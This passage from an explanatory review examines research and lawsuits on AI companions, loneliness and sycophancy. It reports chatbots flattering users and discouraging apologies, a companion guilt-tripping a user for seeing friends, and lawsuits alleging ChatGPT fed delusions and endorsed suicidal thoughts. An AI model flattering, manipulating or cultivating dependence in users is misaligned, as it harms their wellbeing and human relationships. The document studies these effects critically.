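This comparison is much weaker than the others because Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two studies, though they recruited both groups from the same pool. People who sign up for a month of daily sessions may differ from people who sign up for a single session in ways that adjusting for their earlier scores doesn't remove. The abstract's claim that four weeks of AI use brought "no discernible benefit" also fits poorly with the political group's improvement. The randomised results support the narrower conclusion that a warmer chatbot was no better for people's health than a cooler one.

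### Friends, tools and conscious machines

The largest effect in the trial was on how people saw the AI. Relationship-seeking versions moved people 14.5 points towards "friend" on a scale from "more like a tool" to "more like a friend", though the average participant still chose the tool side. Participants who had talked to these versions also rated AI assistants in general 11 points higher on how conscious they seem, and scored 4.9 points higher on questions about whether AI really is conscious, including whether it feels upset when insulted. One conversation made no significant difference to this belief a month later.

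The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's manner and asked people what they believed, and the manner affected their answers. Most people still thought that AI is not conscious, but the result bears on Sparrow's argument that the comfort a robot gives depends on a false belief. If chatbots feel nothing, companies that give them a warm manner are making a false belief more common, whether or not the comfort depends on it.

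### Satisfaction with other people

Turkle predicts that people will start to judge one another by what a chatbot can deliver. Lujain Ibrahim, of the University of Oxford, and colleagues tested a similar idea in early 2026. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* covers five studies, the longest following 1,364 Americans for three weeks.

Participants in that study had 12 conversations about personal matters with one of three chatbots, all built on GPT-4o. The sycophantic one took the user's side. The neutral one set out several points of view, and a second step removed any leftover praise from its replies. The challenging one questioned what the user said. The researchers chose topics in which encouragement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the trial probably shows a larger effect than a month of ordinary questions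 would.

People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social contact than people who talked to the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale). The effect was small (Cohen's d = 0.20). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

The researchers think the sycophantic chatbot raised the standard by which participants judged other people. Both groups felt more understood by other people than by the AI, but the gap was 0.56 points with the neutral chatbot and only 0.13 with the sycophantic one. In a mediation analysis, this narrower gap accounted for 41% of the fall in satisfaction. The gap was narrower mainly because participants rated the sycophantic chatbot higher, and they did not feel significantly less understood by the people around them.

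This is the most direct evidence so far for Turkle's prediction, but it rests on a secondary measure. Ibrahim and colleagues named four main outcomes in advance. Three showed no significant effect: feeling understood by other people, willingness to admit that one might be wrong, and rating oneself above the average person. The fourth was how inclined people were to take personal problems to the AI instead of to friends and family. The sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap between the two by 0.37 points out of 7, so by the end people were almost as willing to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. When researchers measure many things, one or two can reach significance by chance, although the team did correct the satisfaction result for multiple comparisons.

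A separate experiment on single conversations found effects in the same direction. 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice, discussed a problem with a chatbot first, and then said how they expected a conversation with that person to go. After talking to the sycophantic chatbot, they expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (d = 0.18) and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). The second effect could matter more, because if it leads people to skip the conversation, that person never hears about the problem and can't offer to help.

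The trial can't show whether people would have been better off with no AI. It included a no-AI group, but those participants filled in only the first and last surveys, and the question about satisfaction was in the weekly ones. The paper's main text reports no outcomes for this group. Sycophantic AI may make people less satisfied with their friends, or neutral AI may make them more satisfied by helping them see the other side of a quarrel. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* says the strongest studies on whether companions replace human contact have a similar problem, because they lack a control group without AI.

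That review also describes the opposite possibility, that a companion gives people the security to approach others. It cites a survey in which 18% of teenagers used AI companions to practise social interaction, and a study in which people who saw their companion as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. The review calls this its most tentative claim. People who practise with a companion may already have been trying to make friends.

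### Quarrels and apologies

A chatbot that takes the user's side could also affect a particular relationship. In experiments on people's real disputes, Cheng (2026) found that sycophantic AI made participants surer that they were right and more eager to use the chatbot again. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that the research involved 2,405 people and that one conversation reduced their willingness to apologise or settle the conflict by up to 28%. Telling them that the advice came from an AI made no difference, although earlier experiments found that people rate a kind reply as less empathetic when it is labelled as AI.

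Ibrahim's team ran its own check with 1,099 people and found that one sycophantic conversation did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two results can both be right, because someone who has shouted at a flatmate may blame him no more than before and still decide, with a chatbot's encouragement, that they have nothing to apologise for.

### What people choose when they can compare

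In another of Ibrahim's studies, 500 people tried all three chatbots, unlabeled and in random order, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

Each sample lasted only three exchanges, and Kirk and colleagues found that a warm chatbot has its greatest advantage at the beginning. In the British trial, people felt less understood by the AI as the weeks passed, and the decline was faster with the warmer versions. But in the American trial, people felt more understood over time, especially by the sycophantic chatbot. The difference might come from the models or from the topics, since the Americans always discussed personal problems and half of the British participants debated policy.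 Or people might tire of a chatbot's claims about itself but not of its agreement with them. No trial has tested this explanation, which matters for companies that hope to make their products safer by removing only the claims to have feelings.

### Whom people turn to next time

In two experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned each person a partner for a five-minute text conversation and told them whether it was an AI or a human. Only people who had wanted the AI rated it above a human. According to an automated analysis, the AI's replies were equally empathetic whether or not people had wanted it, so the difference came from how people received them.

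Afterwards, Shi and colleagues asked whom people would choose the next time. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The paper presents this as a sign that contact with AI leads to more contact with AI. But its own counts of who wanted what beforehand suggest a different emphasis:

| Assigned partner | Wanted an AI before | Would choose an AI next time |
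|---|---|---|
| AI (529 people) | 68% | 70% |
| Another participant (415 people) | 62% | 46% |

Talking to the AI hardly changed the overall share of people who wanted an AI. Most of the gap arose because people who talked to a human stranger became more willing to do so again. The two questions were worded slightly differently, so the comparison is rough, but people's other answers are consistent with it. People found the stranger far less judgmental than they had feared, by 1.2 points on a 7-point scale, and fear of judgment was one of the main reasons for choosing an AI. The strangers were not especially good at comforting people, as those who had wanted a human and got one felt less supported than they had expected.

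The experiment did raise people's opinion of the emotional support AI offers. Their ratings rose by about one point out of 7 after five minutes with it, including among people who had asked for a human. It is doubtful that such a change lasts. In the British single-conversation study, neither a warm manner nor an emotional topic significantly affected people's interest in AI companionship a month later.

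For evidence over a longer period, Shi and colleagues used the 28-day ChatGPT trial by MIT and OpenAI, which randomly assigned people to personal, impersonal or open conversations. At the start and end, the 981 participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could select more than one answer.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, day 1 | Day 28 | Would choose a person, day 1 | Day 28 |
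|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Talking about personal matters shifted people's preferences towards AI and away from other people, while talking about impersonal ones changed almost nothing. This agrees with the British trial, where emotional conversations increased interest in AI companionship by 7.5 points out of 100. According to the abstract, preferences shifted "only when conversations turned personal". But people in the open group, who could discuss whatever they liked, shifted almost as far towards AI as the personal group did, though only about 10% of their conversations were emotional. Either a little confiding is enough to cause the shift, or people who find ChatGPT good at other things start to trust it with their problems. The open group's shift away from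 people was smaller than the personal group's, and not significantly different from the impersonal group's.

Dropout may have skewed these percentages. On day 1, the share willing to choose AI was already 11 points higher in the personal group than in the impersonal one, a bigger gap than random assignment would normally leave. The researchers excluded more than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled, many for missing daily tasks or surveys. If people who disliked confiding in a chatbot dropped out of the personal group, those who remained would be unusually fond of it. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's day 1 answers, but this wouldn't correct for people leaving because they disliked the conversations.

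The researchers also examined the messages. People were more likely to choose AI at the end if ChatGPT had often validated their feelings or expressed affection, and less likely to choose a person if it had often expressed empathy. The researchers did not assign these behaviours at random, so the behaviours may not have caused the choices. Someone who talks about their troubles gets more sympathy in reply, and may have been coming to prefer AI anyway.

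At the end of the month, 72% of the people in the personal group would still have chosen a person, and 43% would have chosen AI. Shi and colleagues surveyed people's preferences but did not track whom they talked to when something went wrong.

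## Surveys, year-long studies and chat logs

Most people in the trials chatted because researchers paid them to, and few did so for more than a month. Surveys and chat logs cover people who chose to use a chatbot, some of them years ago. Because they chose to, they may have differed from non-users before they started.

### What a second survey adds

A single survey can't separate loneliness that leads people to chatbots from loneliness that chatbots cause. By questioning the same people again, researchers can check which change came first. A common method predicts loneliness at the second survey from answers to the first:

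Later loneliness = *a* × earlier loneliness + *b* × earlier chatbot use

If *b* is positive, people who used chatbots more ended up lonelier than others who had started out equally lonely. A second equation swaps loneliness and use to test whether lonelier people went on to use chatbots more.

The order of events still doesn't prove cause. A woman may start confiding in a chatbot because her closest friend is about to move abroad. When she later becomes lonelier, the cause is her friend's departure, even though the chatbot use came first.

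Crude questions cause a subtler error because two people who both rate their loneliness 4 out of 10 may not be equally lonely. The one who talks to a chatbot every evening is probably lonelier, since lonely people turn to chatbots more. Her later ratings will then tend to be higher than the other person's even if the chatbot has no effect.

### Four surveys in a year

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months. Every four months they asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes, such as advice on life decisions, regular conversation or companionship. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 979 of the 2,149 people who answered at least one survey answered all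 four. In each survey, between 26% and 30% reported some social use.

Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

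Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that a sense of connection is part of a person's stable self-image, while feelings of isolation change more easily. She would expect the changes to be "relatively subtle". Measurement error is another possible explanation. Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question, which makes it hard to match people who were equally isolated at the start. The harmful effect appeared with this cruder measure but not with the better one, which is consistent with part of the effect being an artefact.

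The study makes it less likely that a major life change explains the results. The researchers asked about events such as moving house, break-ups, new relationships and becoming a parent, and none of these led to more chatbot use. These questions would not capture gradual changes, though, such as a friendship slowly cooling. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions. Their finding that disconnected people turn to chatbots is better supported than the other half of their result, because it held on both measures.

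### Wellbeing among Character.AI users

Most people in Folk and Dunn's sample never used a chatbot socially. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-Being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month, 237 of whom also shared chat logs. The survey scored wellbeing from six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging.

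An earlier preprint of the study, *The Rise of AI Companions* (which shares its main title with the Elon University report), gives the fullest figures. Companionship was the main reason for using chatbots for 11.8% of users, but 51.1% described the chatbot they used most in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". People whose main reason was companionship scored about half a point lower on the 7-point wellbeing scale than other users. Single people scored lower than people in relationships by the same amount.

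More intensive use went with higher wellbeing in the sample as a whole. The scale for intensity covers more than hours, since it also asks whether people are proud to say they use character chatbots and would be sorry to lose them. Intensity and willingness to confide had different associations with wellbeing depending on why people used the app:

| One unit more of | Mainly for companionship | Mainly for other reasons |
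|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | −0.01 | +0.29 |
| Willingness to confide in chatbots | −0.31 | +0.07 |

(The figures are differences in wellbeing, worked out from the preprint's regression coefficients.)

Among companionship users, wellbeing was about the same whether they used the app a little or a lot. Among other users, wellbeing was higher at greater intensity, so the gap between the two groups was wider among heavier users. The preprint's summary of the first row, "the more intense the companionship use, the lower the well-being", is therefore misleading.

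The result for confiding is more worrying, because confiding in people usually goes with better wellbeing. But people in trouble have more to confide, and of the conversations with the most personal disclosures, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. Zhang and colleagues can't tell from one survey whether confiding in a chatbot made such people worse or whether they were already unwell. Both patterns in the table also depend on counting only the 11.8% who named companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot. Neither was significant when the researchers counted everyone who described a chatbot as a companion.

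Some claims changed between versions. The preprint's abstract states that the link between companionship and low wellbeing was stronger for people without much human support. Its regressions do not support this, because the estimated difference between people with large and small social networks was close to zero. The revised paper's conclusion mentions only intensity and self-disclosure. Stanford HAI's announcement of the published study, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, still emphasises users with smaller social networks.

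In the donated Character.AI logs, emotional support came up for 80% of the 244 donors, romantic role-play for 68% and dark or taboo role-play for 31%. The preprint presents these figures as shares of sessions, but each one matches a whole number of donors, so they are probably shares of people. Donors chose which conversations to hand over, so the most embarrassing ones may be missing.

### The same users a year later

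Most of the same researchers then surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users for *Living with AI Companions* and reached 439 of them again about a year later, by which time 108 had stopped using chatbots. People who had used chatbots intensively at the start later used them more for companionship and confided in them more, whatever their original reason for using them. This suggests that some people drift into companionship without looking for it.

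People who used chatbots heavily at the first survey tended to still do so a year later, and heavy users at that point had slightly lower wellbeing. This indirect link between earlier use and later wellbeing was significant, with effects between −0.02 and −0.03 standard deviations. Earlier use did not directly predict later wellbeing once the researchers adjusted for earlier wellbeing and use at the second survey.

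The researchers also tested displacement, by asking how much time people spent with others face to face. An indirect effect is the product of two links. For intensity of use, the calculation was:

- Each extra standard deviation of chatbot use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people.
- Each extra standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.14 standard deviations more wellbeing.
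- The effect through lost contact is therefore −0.17 × 0.14, or about −0.02.

An effect of that size would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of wellbeing to about the 49th. The abstract says that lower in-person contact "mainly explained" the link between chatbot use and wellbeing, but this overstates the result. The part of the link that did not run through lost contact was −0.05 or −0.06, more than twice as large as the part that did. The larger part was not statistically significant, but that does not show it was zero.

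The direction of the displacement effect is also uncertain, because chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing were all measured in the second survey. Someone who becomes depressed may stop going out and start talking to a chatbot more, which would produce the same figures. The study had no measure of in-person contact from the first survey, so it cannot show whether that contact fell.

Nearly two-thirds of the original sample did not return, mostly because they had left Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them. At the start, those who returned had used chatbots less intensively and had lower wellbeing than those who did not. The researchers adjusted for such differences but couldn't adjust for whatever happened to the dropouts during the year.

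### Logs of ChatGPT and posts on Reddit

Surveys rely on people's memory and honesty, but companies have records of the conversations themselves. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* describes how Jason Phang and colleagues at OpenAI used these records for a large analysis of how people use ChatGPT emotionally. The analysis accompanied the 28-day ChatGPT trial by MIT and OpenAI. The team also surveyed roughly 4,000 users and examined their conversations with the voice version, according to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025).

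*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) notes, citing earlier research, that emotional conversations appear to be concentrated among the more engaged users. If so, we can learn little about the people at most risk from an average over all ChatGPT users.

Long sessions do not reliably identify these people. Smith and colleagues describe a survey of 404 chatbot users in which longer sessions were linked to loneliness through problematic use, meaning use that people struggle to control or that disrupts their lives.

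Yunhao Yuan and colleagues studied posts on Reddit, where people write about their lives for years without researchers prompting them. The team used a quasi-experiment, which imitates a randomised trial using people who made their own choices. They matched people who took up AI companions with similar people who didn't, then compared how each group's writing changed. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the matched group's change from the companion users' change. As an example with invented numbers, if posts about loneliness rose from 10 to 16 in every 1,000 among companion users and from 10 to 12 among the matched group, the estimated effect would be 6 − 2 = 4 extra posts per 1,000.

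Companion users wrote more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, but they also expressed more grief, which may be healthy, and wrote more about relationships with other people. In interviews with 18 users, some said companions gave them validation and a place to rehearse social situations, while others described over-reliance and withdrawal.

Matching people on their past posts can't rule out the effect of an event that coincided with taking up a companion. A bereavement, for example, could explain why someone took up a companion as well as their grief and loneliness. People may also write more openly about loneliness once they have joined a forum where others do. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, says in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* that the effects depend heavily on context, and that users shouldn't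 assume what feels good now will benefit them in the long term.

### Do isolated people do better or worse?

Surveys in China and Japan don't support critics' common assumption that AI companions are most dangerous for people with few friends. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older people in Guangzhou, China, who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who didn't, and that the difference was larger among people with weaker human ties. A large Japanese study also found the most favourable link between companion use and wellbeing among the loneliest adults, according to *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*.

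These results fit the case of the housebound widower, but neither proves that companions help such people. The Guangzhou study surveyed a non-random sample once. Older people who manage to use a chatbot may also be healthier than those who don't, or have a grandchild who visits and sets it up. Among the Guangzhou users, those who were more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier, even after the researchers adjusted for how often people used it.

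The same support might also affect one person in two opposite ways. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, which surveyed students three times, proposes a model of how this could happen. A chatbot's reassurance could make a shy student less lonely. But if he gets used to company that requires nothing of him, he could become less comfortable talking to classmates and end up lonelier later. If these two effects cancelled out, a study that reports only the total effect would miss both.

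People can also feel close to a chatbot and remain lonely. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, sorted 467 British and American users into five groups, from those who treated the AI as a tool to those with an intimate bond. Users with closer bonds felt more strongly that the relationship gave them care and belonging, but loneliness differed only slightly between the groups. The first finding is nearly circular, since people who feel close to an AI will describe the relationship as close. The weak link with loneliness is more informative. It counts against both the hope that a deep bond cures loneliness and the fear that it makes people much lonelier.

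Sahandi and Banks also found deep companionship among people who did not think the AI had a mind. This is further evidence against Sparrow's claim that the main benefits depend on a false belief.

### Addiction or attachment?

Researchers have used both "addiction" and "attachment" to describe heavy reliance on a chatbot, and the choice of word affects what would count as help. A clinician would try to bring an addiction under control but wouldn't treat someone for being attached to a friend. Addiction to social chatbots has no official diagnosis, according to *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use.

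A 2026 review of 12 studies in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, found evidence of meaningful bonds with AI chatbots, but not of a full attachment or a distinct addiction. Dolan (2026) sets out the definitions in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots*. In psychology, an attachment has four features: a person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, draws on them for the confidence to explore the world, and suffers when separated from them. Problematic use means losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities or continuing despite real harm.

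The review is not exhaustive, and the records of its original literature search were lost. But its criticism of loose terms is justified, because distress at separation can count as evidence for either diagnosis. When Replika removed erotic role-play, users reacted with grief and anger. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a clinical review, compares these reactions to withdrawal, but a widow can also feel grief and anger without having been addicted to her husband. To distinguish addiction from grief, researchers would need to know whether users had tried and failed to cut down, and what they had given up to keep talking to the chatbot.

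*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the confusion. Agarwal and colleagues collected 248,830 Reddit posts about AI companions and looked for six signs of behavioural addiction in the interactions people described. One standard sign is tolerance, the need for more of something to get the same effect, which they relabel "attachment to chatbot". Another is mood modification, which would include feeling better after telling a companion about a bad day. They found it in 38% of the interactions with AI romantic partners.

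Their most useful finding concerns disruption to people's lives, which is closer to what clinicians mean by addiction. Disruption appeared more often with AI coaches (25%) and guardians (19%) than with romantic partners, which attract most of the public concern. But a coach may disrupt someone's life because they follow its advice, not because they can't stop talking to it. The researchers also kept only popular posts from the large Character.AI forum, and dramatic stories tend to be popular.

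Suh and colleagues measured problematic use directly, in 114 American adults whose motives for using AI they had measured a year earlier. The scores were low, averaging 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. Seven people (6.1%) scored above the midpoint, and nobody averaged as high as "somewhat agree". People with stronger motives of any kind, including practical ones, had higher scores a year later. Using AI to manage feelings and overcome difficulties explained about three times as much of this link as frequency of use did.

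This supports the view that the reason for using a chatbot matters more than the amount, but part of the result comes from overlap in the questions. The problematic-use scale covers turning to AI to relieve anxiety or helplessness, which is itself a way of managing feelings. Suh and colleagues also left out two questions from the original scale, about irritability when ChatGPT is unavailable and failed attempts to cut down, because another questionnaire in their survey covered similar ground. Those two questions come closest to measuring withdrawal and loss of control, so a low score is weak evidence that someone isn't addicted.

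People who were lonely at the follow-up had somewhat higher scores for problematic use, but loneliness 14 months earlier did not predict those scores. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. It also lost some of the people most likely to have problems, since those who dropped out were more impulsive and more often had a mental health condition (74%, compared with 47% of those who stayed).

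## Users' accounts, clinical cases and lawsuits

Interviews, forum posts, chat logs and court complaints provide details about some people whom surveys and averages miss, including a few whom a chatbot may have greatly helped or harmed.

### Young adults with AI partners

For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Many had started when they were lonely, on bad terms with their families or worried about exams. Most thought the relationship had been good for their wellbeing.

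One woman said that while she was studying for exams, she stopped playing video games and joining calls with her friends, and texted her AI companion every night until she fell asleep. It kept telling her that she was funny and good company. When she started college, she had the confidence to approach people she would otherwise have felt too awkward to talk to, and she made many friends. A survey during her exams would have found that the companion was displacing her friends, but one a few months later might have found that it had helped her make new ones.

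Other accounts are less happy. A woman whose chats had grown from two hours to the whole day skipped classes and stopped studying. Another credits her companion with teaching her to pause when she is angry, but finds it harder to comfort people now that she is used to receiving all the comfort. A third has become less interested in talking to her boyfriend, whom she calls "probably the biggest victim". One man compares Grok, his "perfect model", with the people he meets, much as Turkle predicts. Four of the 16 had either wondered whether they might one day meet their companion outside the chat, in this life or the next, or firmly believed they would.

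Seven of the 16 broke up with their companions, and five of those went back. One woman, who couldn't stay away for more than a few days, compared the relationship to taking drugs. But another had turned to a chatbot after breaking up with a human partner. She saw more of her friends as she recovered, and deleted the app about two months later.

Pang and colleagues found a similar mixture among the 30 people they interviewed. They propose an "AI amplifier effect", in which the AI intensifies whatever emotional state the user is in. Some of their examples fit this poorly. One withdrawn woman designed a lively, confident partner that encouraged her to go out and meet people. When another woman mentioned seeing her friends, her partner went quiet and said it hoped she wouldn't forget it, which made her feel guilty. In both cases, the companion pushed against the user's inclinations, so its character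 seems to have mattered as well as her state of mind.

### The "My Boyfriend is AI" forum

*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit community with more than 27,000 members. About 10% of posts described a relationship that developed unintentionally while the person was using AI for something else, often work, while 6.5% described a deliberate choice. ChatGPT appeared in 36.7% of posts and Replika in 1.6%.

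| What the post reported | Share of all posts |
|---|---|
| Clear net benefit | 25.4% |
| Less loneliness | 12.2% |
| Help through a crisis | 4.2% |
| Emotional dependency or addiction | 9.5% |
| Confusion about what is real | 4.6% |
| Avoiding real relationships | 4.3% |
| Clear net harm | 3.0% |

Posts reporting a net benefit outnumber those reporting net harm by more than eight to one, but this ratio is weak evidence about users in general. The forum exists for people who value these relationships, and people who gave up on AI partners have little reason to post there. Popular posts may also differ from other posts.

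Some of the figures are also weaker than they look. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write that 71% of posts "report no negative effects", but these posts just didn't mention any, and people sharing a picture of a happy couple wouldn't usually list drawbacks. The 72.1% of users they describe as single include everyone who didn't mention a human partner. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the posts, and a second model agreed with it only moderately.

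The figures show that people can feel dependent without feeling worse off. Since 9.5% of posts mentioned dependency and only 3.0% reported net harm, at least two-thirds of the posts about dependency did not report net harm. One user panicked at the thought of losing their companion and accepted that this might be emotional dependency, but added, "I don't care". The remark is hard to interpret, because either a contented user or one in denial could have written it.

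### Reliance and overreliance in chat logs

Chat logs can reveal behaviour that users don't notice or wouldn't admit to. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 114 conversations that 110 adults donated from Character.AI and Replika, leaving out pure role-play. It defines emotional overreliance as reliance that becomes increasingly intense or compulsive, excludes other people or reduces the user's autonomy.

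At least one of 14 related behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Five conversations contained about 61% of those messages. The list includes mild behaviours, such as sharing details of one's private life and feeling less alone, so the 63.2% is less alarming than it sounds. The most widespread behaviour was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, for example by asking about its life as a spy. Behaviours closer to the definition were rare. Five conversations contained a sign that the user felt no need to talk to others, and one contained a sign of compulsive return.

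Nguyen and colleagues found harm linked to the chatbot in 12 conversations (10.5%), mostly negative emotion or dependency. Their list of overreliance behaviours also includes dependence on the AI, so the method itself creates some overlap between overreliance and harm. Some examples of harm are debatable. One woman felt bad because a conversation had made her realise that she shouldn't have made fun of her boyfriend's interests, but that realisation may have benefited him.

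A few cases suggest how reliance might deepen. One man asked a chatbot called Psychologist why a girl he liked had changed towards him. He found its advice useful, came back repeatedly, and eventually asked whether he should still try to see her. He had moved from seeking comfort to letting the chatbot guide his decisions. But most of the logs are too short to show how common this is. Of the 63 people whose logs had usable dates, half had histories spanning about two and a half hours or less.

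### Treatment and crises

Some of the young adults in Chen and Hiniker's study were also receiving mental health treatment. One man sees his therapist twice a week and uses his companions to calm down when he has an autistic meltdown between sessions. A woman with depression and anxiety takes her medication more reliably because her companion reminds her. Another man found that his companion eased his exam anxiety so much that he stopped his medication and therapy. He is pleased with the result, but Chen and Hiniker cite advice that patients should usually make such decisions with their therapist.

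Other people believe that a chatbot saved their lives. One member of the Reddit forum wrote that "the fact that I am here typing this out is a testament to her". *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. About 30 of them, or 3%, reported that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts.

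These people know best how they felt, and it would be rash to dismiss all their accounts, but they can't know what would have happened without the chatbot. Some might have called a friend, or the crisis might have passed. Others might have had nobody to call, like the forum user who relied on a companion to prevent self-harm because the people they had last confided in had abandoned them. The 3% is therefore the share of students who credited Replika, not a measured fall in suicidal thoughts. A survey of users also leaves out anyone who died, and may miss those who quit because the chatbot made them feel worse.

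Benefit and distress can come from the same relationship. A woman in the study by Nguyen and colleagues told her AI partner that it had saved her and helped keep her alive. She also felt guilty about not spending more time with it, and complained that it no longer sent her poems and flowers.

### Losing a companion

Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play in February 2023. Moderators of its Reddit forum pinned suicide hotlines, and some users compared the change to losing a human partner, according to Pang and colleagues. The backlash helped persuade the company to restore the feature for existing users.

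OpenAI caused a similar reaction in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Members of "My Boyfriend is AI" wrote that their partners had become cold or unrecognisable. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers, and one member applied for a 13-hour shift to afford the subscription and "get my baby back". Others saved old conversations and wrote descriptions of their partner's style to recreate it in a new model. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

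The grief is good evidence that these users were attached to a particular character. GPT-5 was just as available and could talk about the same things, so people who only wanted a distraction would have had little reason to grieve. But grief doesn't show that the relationship had been harming them, since people also grieve for things that were good for them. A woman who cried over losing GPT-4o was worse off than a week earlier, but whether she was worse off than if she had never used it depends on what the relationship had done for her and what it had displaced.

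Losing a companion can be harmful in itself. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study of the shutdown of Soulmate, another companion app, after which some users reported anxiety and trouble sleeping. A company can therefore hurt attached users by changing a product it should never have released in that form. Safety measures can also hurt users. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study told a chatbot that she loved it, and it replied that she should love someone in the real world. She found this painful and spent three or four days asking it to be her partner before it agreed.

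None of this shows how common such grief is. About 17% of the top forum posts were about updates and loss, but the sample ends in the month GPT-5 came out, and users who barely noticed the change had no reason to write about it.

### Lawsuits against Character.AI

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he had become deeply attached to one of its characters, experienced it as a romantic partner and withdrawn from other activities. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), an app company's review of court records, sets out the legal arguments. Garcia claimed, among other things, that the app was a defective product. Character.AI and its co-defendants replied that the constitutional right to free speech barred all her claims, and that the app was not a product in the legal sense. Google, which she also sued, said it had not made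 or distributed the app.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She ruled that the app was a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, such as an alleged lack of age checks, rather than the ideas expressed in it. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is speech. The ruling was important to critics of engagement-driven design because it let a family challenge how a company had built its app. But a judge takes the alleged facts as true at this stage, so Conway did not decide whether the app had caused the boy's death.

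No jury will decide Garcia's claims, because the parties settled. Her case ended in October 2026, along with family suits from Texas, Colorado and New York, and the terms of her settlement are not in the court record. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy the same month. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) mentions significant revenue problems as well as the lawsuits, so the bankruptcy is not evidence of liability either.

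### Lawsuits against OpenAI

A California court coordinated 12 suits against OpenAI in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves. By December the number of coordinated suits had grown to 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, published by lawyers for some of the plaintiffs, traces the original cases to GPT-4o. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes one of these cases, in which the family of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin alleges that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after the upgrade to that model.

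The most direct allegation about engagement is in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a 16-year-old filed in August 2025. They claim that OpenAI designed GPT-4o's memory, displays of empathy and flattery to make users dependent. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused their son's death. It said that he had broken its terms of use and had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

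OpenAI has admitted that one update made GPT-4o too sycophantic. This supports the families' account of how the model could behave, but each family must still show that this behaviour contributed to a particular death or injury.

| Case | Main allegation | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia against Character.AI | A defective app caused a 14-year-old's death | Settled and dismissed in October |
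| Texas, Colorado and New York families against Character.AI | Various harms to children, including manipulation and isolation | Settled and dismissed in October |
| Coordinated California suits against OpenAI | ChatGPT worsened delusions and suicidal thoughts | 33 suits by December |
| Estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg against OpenAI | ChatGPT fed his delusions before he killed his mother and himself | Judge refused to dismiss it in April |
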